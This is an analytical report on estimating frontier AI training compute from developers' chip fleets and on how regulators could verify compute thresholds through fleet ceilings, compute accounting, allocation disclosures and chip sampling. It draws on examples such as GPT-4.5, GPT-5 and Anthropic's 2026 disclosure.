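At the reference settings, the capacity of Colossus 1 appears to be only about 1.2 times the training compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that estimate depends on the size of Colossus, the close match is weak evidence that xAI gave most of its chips to one model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. A cost estimate for a closed model is usually chip-hours multiplied by a price, so it isn't an independent check. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours, which $500 million would buy at $1.42 an hour.

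The estimate also depends on the assumed utilisation. If the run had achieved the 11% utilisation given in xAI's leaked memo, the same chips and days would have produced just over a quarter as many operations.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about where and when OpenAI trained the model than about how many FLOP the training used, so it estimated the cost from the cluster. Satellite images and a third-party estimate of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, gave a range for the number of chips. Epoch AI thought the run had probably started in May 2024 and ended in September.

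| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| H100-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |
| FLOP at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 |

The first three rows give Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles, with their geometric mean in between. The other rows are calculated from these by multiplication. The outer columns are more extreme than they look, because all three inputs would have to be low or high together.

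OpenAI had about 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, if its fleet grew steadily that year. GPT-4.5's training run therefore used about 32% of the fleet, or 20–50% across Epoch AI's range of estimates for the cluster's size. The run accounted for only about 6% of OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill for 2024.

Most of the difference comes from the run lasting about a third of the year. Using 32% of the chips for that long takes about 10% of the year's chip-hours. The average fleet over the year was slightly larger than the mid-year fleet, but this hardly changes the result.

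The rest comes from price. An average fleet of about 213,000 H100e supplies 1.9 billion chip-hours in a year. Dividing $6.8 billion by that gives $3.63 per chip-hour, compared with $2.12 at the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI paid $3.63 for the run's chips too, the run cost about $670 million, or 10% of the budget, equal to its share of chip-hours. OpenAI may have paid more than the market rate, or its bill may include storage and other services. It may also have had more chips than Epoch AI estimates, which would lower both the hourly price and GPT-4.5's share of chip-hours.

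On these figures, the compute ceiling is 2.3 times GPT-4.5's compute for the mid-2024 fleet and 4.5 times for the year-end fleet. This comparison is less circular than the one for Grok, because the fleet estimate comes from OpenAI's reported power and the cluster estimate from a single site. But it still depends on OpenAI having used most of the Goodyear cluster for the whole run, and if it used half, both ratios double.

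Agreement between forecasters doesn't settle this. Dean thought OpenAI had done one pretraining run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, close to the middle estimate in the table. Dean assumed 100,000 H100s running for four months at 30% utilisation, and chose that number of chips because OpenAI seemed to have a single cluster of about that size. The table's estimate was probably based on the same site, so the two estimates share their most important input.

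In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, which is evidence about training compute that doesn't depend on any cluster. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.902 for the reasoning model o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's lower loss fits Epoch AI's view that it took several times as much pretraining as GPT-4o. The loss can't confirm how many FLOP the run used, because better data and methods also lower it.

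Estimates for OpenAI's other models from the period are even less precise. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI trained it around the end of 2023, when the fleet was about 103,000 H100e, the factor was between 6 and 32. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the estimate ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, so the factor would still span a hundredfold range even with an exact count of OpenAI's chips.

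### GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation begins with reasoning training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods then made extra post-training so useful that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's round numbers, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and depends on the test used to compare models.

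This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it chose to. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or trained a smaller model until it had used as much total compute. Epoch AI argues that either plan would have taken too long. Post-training a large model requires expensive experiments and many suitable tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training on a smaller model as it could in the time available.

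Meanwhile, its fleet grew to about 820,000 H100e by mid-2025, four times as many as a year earlier, by interpolation between Epoch AI's year-end estimates.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 200,000 H100e (mid-2024) | 820,000 H100e (mid-2025) |
| Reference ceiling | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Run's compute | about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| Overstatement factor | 2.3 | probably over 10 |

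OpenAI's total fleet capacity grew fourfold between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while the training run shrank. An analyst who had worked out GPT-4.5's share of the fleet and applied it to GPT-5 would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of more than four. OpenAI was using the extra chips to serve more users and to expand R&D, where its compute spending was rising from about $5 billion a year to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI thinks that, including experiments, GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

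OpenAI has not published either model's training FLOP, and the comparison depends on the same cluster estimate for GPT-4.5, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary, because once post-training made up a large part of the total, increasing it further would make the whole run bigger. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

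OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 机器之心, an analysis by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026. Either larger training runs or better methods would produce that pattern.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic first commented publicly on a model's compute to correct an article on new AI models that the writer Ethan Mollick published in early 2025. The company contacted Mollick after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Mollick's note, which Willison quotes, adds that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger.

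The training cost gives a narrower range for the overstatement factor than the upper limit of 10^26 FLOP does. If "a few tens of millions" means $20–50 million, it buys 10–25 million H100-hours at $2 each, or about 1.4–3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with a reference ceiling of 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the factor is then between 18 and 45. The limit alone shows only that the factor is above 6.

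The conversion assumes rented H100s, while Anthropic also used Amazon's and Google's chips. It is also unclear which training the cost covers. In figures Anthropic published in 2026, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.279, which suggests that they may share a base model. If Anthropic counted only the work specific to version 3.7, all the training behind it cost more and the factor is lower.

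### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic made a much broader disclosure on 4 December 2026, when it said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the state of the art and that many had taken far less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish added that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models.

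Comparing Anthropic's figure for its training runs with Epoch AI's estimates of its fleet is the best available test of the fleet ceiling for a leading closed developer. Anthropic knows what its runs used, so its figure doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of its chips. Epoch AI derived the fleet estimates from power capacity and cloud spending, without using the size of any Claude model.

The factor depends on the date of the fleet used to calculate the ceiling. The last column gives the share of the fleet's chips that a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would occupy for 90 days.

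| Fleet | H100e | Reference ceiling | Factor for a 10^26 FLOP run | Chip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 209,000 | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 16% |
| Mid-2025, interpolated | 499,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 15 | 7% |
| End of 2025 | 1.19 million | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 37 | 3% |
| Mid-2026, if the fleet quadruples that year | 2.4 million | 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 73 | 1.4% |

These factors are minimums for any model under the line. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have a factor of 122 against the end-2025 fleet. Over Epoch AI's 90% interval for fleet capacity at the end of 2025, the minimum ranges from 26 to 53.

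The right row depends on the model, because the fleet should match the dates of the run. If Anthropic released a model in early 2026, it probably did most of the pretraining in the second half of 2025, which puts the minimum between 15 and 37. For a model it pretrained in the spring and released in September, the minimum is higher than 37. The factor of 6 applies only if a model released in 2026 still relied on pretraining from around the start of 2025.

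A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have used about 7% of Anthropic's mid-2025 fleet, the same share that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used of Meta's AI lab's year-end fleet. A share that small therefore doesn't require Anthropic to have used its chips in an unusual way.

A run of this size has also become a small share of Anthropic's spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $140 million, would have taken about a third of Anthropic's 2023 compute budget, but less than a day and a half of spending at the 2026 rate.

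### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic gave no total for any individual model, so outsiders don't know how far below the threshold each one was. The claim that "most" were below it is also weak, because Anthropic releases models in several sizes. Its 5.5 generation, for example, includes Haiku and Sonnet models with smaller base models than Opus 5.5. If all the small models are below the threshold, they account for much of the majority. Anthropic did say that some of the models had advanced the frontier, which rules out a majority made up only of small models, but it didn't say which ones.

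Anthropic also hasn't published its counting method. The total includes post-training, according to the clarification that backslashN cites, but it is unclear how the company counts a model that continues from an earlier one. Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and each of three successive updates adds 10^25. No single stage reaches the threshold, but a cumulative count would put the third update above it, at 1.1 × 10^26.

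Vladimir_Nesov, the forum commenter cited earlier, thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining their existing models in this way. Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the result depends on whether Anthropic counts any of Mythos 5's compute in Opus 4.8's total.

Omitting the models above the line matters most, because a ceiling is supposed to limit a developer's largest run. Vladimir_Nesov thinks that Opus 5.5 may be among them, as well as Mythos and Fable, and considers the case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The factor would then be about 5 against the mid-2025 fleet or 12 against the year-end fleet. So the factor of 37 may be right for a typical Claude model but several times too high for the largest.

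Fleet capacity may also overstate the compute of a single training run by a smaller factor for other developers than for Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic can't see its rivals' training figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If it is right, a rival with the same fleet would need a larger run to produce an equally good model.

### Why capability is a poor guide to compute

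An outsider might try to avoid the circularity by estimating a model's training compute from its performance. This worked reasonably well when better models generally took more compute. By September 2025, however, Epoch AI had noticed that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had taken less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some models with larger runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat them.

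Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and Anthropic's loss figures are some evidence for this. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a pretraining loss of 0.250. Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 in September with a smaller base model. Vladimir_Nesov estimates that new pretraining methods from 2026 would let a run of 10^26 FLOP match an older one of about 3 × 10^26. An analyst who assumed the older methods would overestimate the newer run's compute about threefold.

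Post-training weakens the link further. On the index Anthropic uses to combine many tests into one score, the three Sonnet models with the same loss scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though o3 had the higher loss. Post-training takes compute, but the amount can't be inferred from the gains.

机器之心 reports that Kaplan goes further, saying that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

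### An estimate that changed

Vladimir_Nesov guessed the size of Claude Opus from what Anthropic charges for it and the profit Anthropic seems to make on each answer, rather than from a cluster. A larger model costs more to run, so the price and margin together suggest a size.

That reasoning led to about 650 billion active parameters. At 120 training tokens per parameter, the model would have learned from 78 trillion tokens, and the 6 × P × D rule gives

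6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's statement, Vladimir_Nesov lowered the size to about 450 billion active parameters and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The total falls by a factor of about four. Halving the ratio cuts it by a factor of two, and the smaller size cuts it by another factor of two, because size enters the formula twice: once as the number of parameters and again in the amount of training text, which is a multiple of that number.

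To keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's margins, Vladimir_Nesov also had to assume that the company's chips run less efficiently when serving customers, at about 40% of their rated performance instead of 60–70%. All three new values are plausible, as were the old ones. If these Opus models are among those below the line, outside evidence had left room for an error of at least a factor of three.

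The new estimate agrees with Anthropic's statement but can't confirm it, because Vladimir_Nesov chose its inputs so that the total would come out below 10^26 FLOP.

### The shares forecasters assumed

Forecasters need a rule for estimating a training run's compute from fleet capacity, because they write about models that don't exist yet. Dean assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and that a leading company would use about the same share through 2026.

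That 40% is much higher than the 7% of 2024 spending that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's final runs. The gap is partly due to definitions, since Dean's category covers training in general and Epoch AI counts only runs that led to released models. But Dean also allotted only 4% to research experiments and 20% to synthetic data, while in Epoch AI's breakdown, experiments and everything else outside the final runs took most of OpenAI's compute.

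Dean's own example also falls short of 40%. In it, 100,000 H100s pretrain for four months and another 100,000 do reinforcement learning for two and a half months, for a total of 650,000 chip-months. With an average fleet of 250,000, OpenAI had 3 million chip-months that year. The example uses 22% of that total, and its pretraining run alone uses 13%.

The larger share matters because Dean then gave all of it to one model at a time. The forecast's fictional leading company trains a model called Agent-1 from July 2025 to February 2026. The world has 18 million H100e in that period, the company uses 9% of them, and 40% of those train Agent-1:

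18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100e

Over eight months at 30% utilisation, that many chips do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The forecast gives the company a fleet of 1.6 million H100e, quite close to the 1.35 million or so that OpenAI probably had in the middle of that period. The training run is much harder to match with any known model. Even Agent-1's predecessor, which finishes training in May 2025, takes 10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and about four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute of its later models, so one of them could have come closer to Agent-1.

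Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use a different denominator. To forecast how many models would cross legal thresholds, they estimated each year's largest run as a fraction of the compute that all developers together used to train that year's released models. In Epoch AI's database, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the total in 2020 and Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023, they drew the share at random from between 5% and 50%. They expected the share to fall as more developers trained at the largest scale.

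| Source | Run | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 2024 | All training runs | OpenAI's compute for the year | 40% |
| Dean, 2024 | One pretraining run | OpenAI's compute for the year | 13% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's chip-hours for the year | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-5, if smaller than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's chip-hours for the year | under 2.4% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A Claude model under 10^26 FLOP | Anthropic's chip-hours for 2025 | under 1.4% |
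| Kumar and Manning | Largest run of the year | All developers' training of released models | 5–50% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, and using it to estimate a chip count would produce a huge error. All models in Epoch AI's database released in 2023 total 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP of compute. If that total grew 4.1-fold a year, the median rate that Kumar and Manning assume for AI compute, it reached about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025. The largest run would then be between 1.1 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for Grok 4.

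Estimating the largest run from the world's chips gives a much higher figure. About 9.7 million H100e were running on average in 2025, enough for 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP over the year at 40% utilisation. Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models, a split based on Dean's work. If the largest run used 5% to 50% of that training compute, it would come to between 2.4 × 10^27 and 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 5 to 50 times the estimate for Grok 4. The released models in the database used only a small part of the compute the world's chips could supply, so a run's share of the database total can't be used as its share of the world total.

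Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. They assume that developers will keep dividing training compute among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. If more developers can build frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic says it has, the number could be lower even if total compute grows as expected.

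Anthropic's next large model will be a further test. The company announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining by at least six weeks. Vladimir_Nesov now expects the run to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit. If Anthropic quadruples its fleet in 2026, it will have about 4.8 million H100e at the end of the year and a reference ceiling of 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, ten times the compute expected for the run.

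## What a fleet-based ceiling can verify

A fleet-based ceiling can expose an exaggerated claim about the size of a training run but not an understated one, as the dispute over DeepSeek-V3 illustrated. Regulators have more reason to worry about understatement, because legal duties begin above a threshold and a developer can avoid them by reporting a lower number. A ceiling can still show that a developer's fleet is too small to reach the threshold.

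The further a claim exceeds the ceiling, the stronger the evidence that it is false. A claim to have trained a 10^26 FLOP model in 90 days on Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s would be 22 times the reference ceiling. Even at their full 8-bit speed for an entire year, those chips could do only 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A claim of twice the reference ceiling would be much harder to rule out, because a 180-day run could explain it.

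### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, proposes a stricter replacement that would require companies operating in the US to register every run above 10^25 FLOP.

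When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to 凤凰网. Sam McCandlish argued that the higher threshold could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and considers that reasonable.

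In October, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill, reportedly written by Anthropic, that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He said the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups, in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Whether the bill would cover that startup also depends on other conditions, such as the bill's definition of a large developer.

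The number of models a compute threshold covers depends heavily on where it is set. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, about twice their forecast for 10^26. They also consider a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steadier 14–16 new models a year, but to apply it a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which it can't get from a fleet ceiling.

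Another option is to limit something other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Measuring loss wouldn't require counting chips, but Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone wouldn't cover what a model learns at that stage.

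### Which developers a ceiling can clear

At the reference settings, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100e for 90 days or about 8,000 for a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many.

The table divides several fleets by these numbers. A result below 1 means the fleet is too small. The figures for the five largest developers are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Fleet | H100e | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^26 FLOP in a year | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days |
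|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 54 | 217 | 536 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 49 | 198 | 487 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 37 | 148 | 366 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 31 | 124 | 306 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 19 | 77 | 189 |
| DeepSeek, high estimate for early 2025 | 24,500 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Alps supercomputer | 10,752 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek, low estimate for early 2025 | 6,200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
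| Jean Zay, H100s only | 1,456 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The test doesn't distinguish between the five largest developers. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, SpaceXAI had 17 times the chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. More precise estimates of these fleets wouldn't change the result.

The test still works for smaller fleets. Jean Zay has clearly too few H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Alps is too small to reach that total in 90 days but could just about reach it in a year, so whether the ceiling rules out such a run depends on how long a run the regulator thinks possible. At 10^25 FLOP, a ceiling can rule out a run for far fewer developers. It can't do so for Alps or even for the low estimate of DeepSeek's fleet, and for Jean Zay's H100s it rules out only runs shorter than about 200 days.

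To clear a small developer, the regulator has to count the developer's rented chips, which ownership records miss. A company with no chips of its own could rent enough for a 10^26 FLOP run for about $140 million. Epoch AI estimated that the five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty of capacity outside them.

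The ceiling also has to cover the same period as the legal definition. The EU counts a model's cumulative training compute, so a developer that keeps training last year's model could exceed the threshold with a fleet too small to reach it in one year.

Most new Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a 2026 disclosure, which makes verification harder. backslashN worries that this undermines proposals to monitor only the clusters large enough to train dangerous models, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Lowering the threshold to catch such models brings many more fleets above it. For example, 5,000 H100s can do 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

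### Counting clusters

The 2023 executive order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. The rule initially applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by links of over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating, or half as many at their 8-bit rating. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, a cluster of that speed does 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

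The rule was meant to measure how many chips could train a model together, which is closer to what a regulator needs than the number a company owns. But Heim and Koessler note that it concerned only the possession of computing infrastructure, which a company can also use to run finished models. A cluster report wouldn't show whether anyone had trained a model there, and the company reporting it would often be a cloud provider instead of the developer. Training across several sites has since made the size of a single data centre a less reliable limit on a training run.

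### Whether a loose bound is good enough

A regulator that wants to miss no large model should prefer a bound that is always too high to one that is sometimes too low. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and false alarms are acceptable in such a filter.

This is a good reason to use the ceiling to decide which companies to question, but the ceiling doesn't help a regulator check their answers. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's fleet could have done 37 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the company had declared one, the fleet would have had capacity for 36 more. If 40% of the chips had spent the whole period serving customers, it would still have had capacity for about 21 more.

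Safely lowering the ceiling for a developer requires evidence of how that developer used its chips. Dividing the ceiling by a typical overstatement factor gives a reasonable estimate for a developer that allocates its chips as others do. But a developer with a large undeclared run may be using its chips in an unusual way, and averages can't rule that out.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In full accounting, the developer assigns every chip-hour in its fleet to a workload, and an inspector checks the assignments. Whatever the inspector can't confirm is the remainder:

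remainder = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours

largest undeclared run = remainder × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, lets inspectors verify it, and then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

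A fleet of a million H100e supplies 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days and has a reference ceiling of 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If inspectors can verify 95% of those hours, 108 million remain unverified, the amount 50,000 chips supply in the same period. At 40% utilisation, the unverified hours are enough for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which lowers the bound by a factor of 20.

| Unverified share of the fleet | Largest undeclared run in 90 days | Largest undeclared run in a year |
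|---|---|---|
| 100% (chip count only) | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 20% | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 5% | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

An unverified share of 5% is still too large to rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP. The share has to be below about 3.3% over 90 days or 0.8% over a year. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the limits are 0.33% and 0.08%.

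Those limits shrink as fleets grow. If a fleet of a million H100e quadruples in a year, the 90-day limit for 10^26 FLOP falls from 3.3% to 0.8%. If the legal threshold stays fixed, inspectors would need to be four times as precise to keep the same guarantee.

Idle time needs verification too. If a company reports that 7% of a million-H100e fleet was idle and nobody can confirm it, that capacity alone could have supplied 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

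The remainder is much smaller than the fleet's total capacity, but it is still only an upper bound on a single training run. The unverified hours may be spread across chips that couldn't have trained one model together, or across times that don't overlap.

### What a published allocation would contain

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a scheme for this kind of accounting. They want developers to reduce the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable. They argue that any limit on compute depends on accounting for all of it. They wrote the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

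Each company would log every workload in a database, with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. For research jobs, the entry would also record the owner, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it would record the model, the account that made the request, the number of tokens and whether the output later became training data.

The company would then convert all the hours into one unit, such as H100e, and sort the workloads into categories, using both AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

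| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and training that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% |

A company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks. It would include the ratios used to convert between chip types, an error estimate, and any discrepancies an outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the research the company says doesn't improve capabilities. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to appear in the sample. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then moving the figures to a channel with stronger penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures.

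The published breakdown alone would lower the ceiling on a training run only a little. On a million-H100e fleet, the 64% for capabilities is 640,000 H100e, enough for 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That share includes both final runs and experiments, so readers couldn't tell whether the company had trained one huge model or many small ones. An auditor with the underlying log could find out by adding up the jobs behind each model.

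Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to misreport. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a fleet of a million H100e could carry out an undeclared run of about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Auditors could still distinguish a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities from one that uses 20%, the level in Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown. The scheme is therefore better suited to enforcing a cap on a whole category of compute use than to proving that no single run crossed a legal threshold.

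*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project (the research group behind AI 2027), instead suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check these shares. The remaining 5% of a million-H100e fleet could still do a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so these minimums would slow research but might not keep models below 10^26 FLOP.

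Anthropic has published a rough breakdown of its research compute for one week. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measurements such as compute allocation.

### Deciding which work counts

An audited log still needs rules for sorting its entries. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that restricting the activities covered by a good definition should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies adjust or relabel their work. They also say that experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even when they disagree about how useful it is.

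The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Like a fleet ceiling, it leaves nothing out but greatly overstates the total. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research and keep giving the public access to their models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They aren't concerned about activities that use very little compute.

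The AI Futures Project would avoid some of these judgements by making companies publish the results of their required safety research and most of its code. A company that used the compute for that research to improve its models would then share the improvements with its competitors. The auditor would mainly need to check that the work was public, which is easier than deciding what it was for.

A legal threshold for one model needs different rules, which define the jobs that count as its training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that regulations often leave out work that makes a model more capable, such as distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles meant to make such rules practical and hard to game without discouraging developers from managing risks. For instance, if safety tests counted toward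 the threshold, a developer close to it would have a reason to run fewer. An auditor with a complete log could recalculate a model's total whenever the definition changed.

### Checking the log

Research on verification began before these proposals. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the field to a paper, published shortly before the release of GPT-3 in 2020, that called for checking claims about AI with methods from computer security and cryptography. One such claim is that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones.

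Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system specifically for checking training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain to prevent anyone from building a large untracked fleet. The design aims to keep the developer's models, data and training settings confidential, and it does not apply to consumer computers.

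Inspectors could test a low claim directly by taking snapshots of only a sample of chips. Suppose an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 32,500 chips in a fleet of a million. A randomly chosen chip has a 3.25% chance of being part of the run, so the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes none from the run is 0.9675^*n*. This falls below 5% at 91 chips. For a run of 10^25 FLOP on 3,250 chips, inspectors would need to check about 920. This works only if they know about every chip and can tell from a snapshot whether the chip is part of a declared run.

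Scher and Thiergart describe other ways to check a log. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also try to infer what chips are doing from measurements such as power use, though Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to mislead the inspectors.

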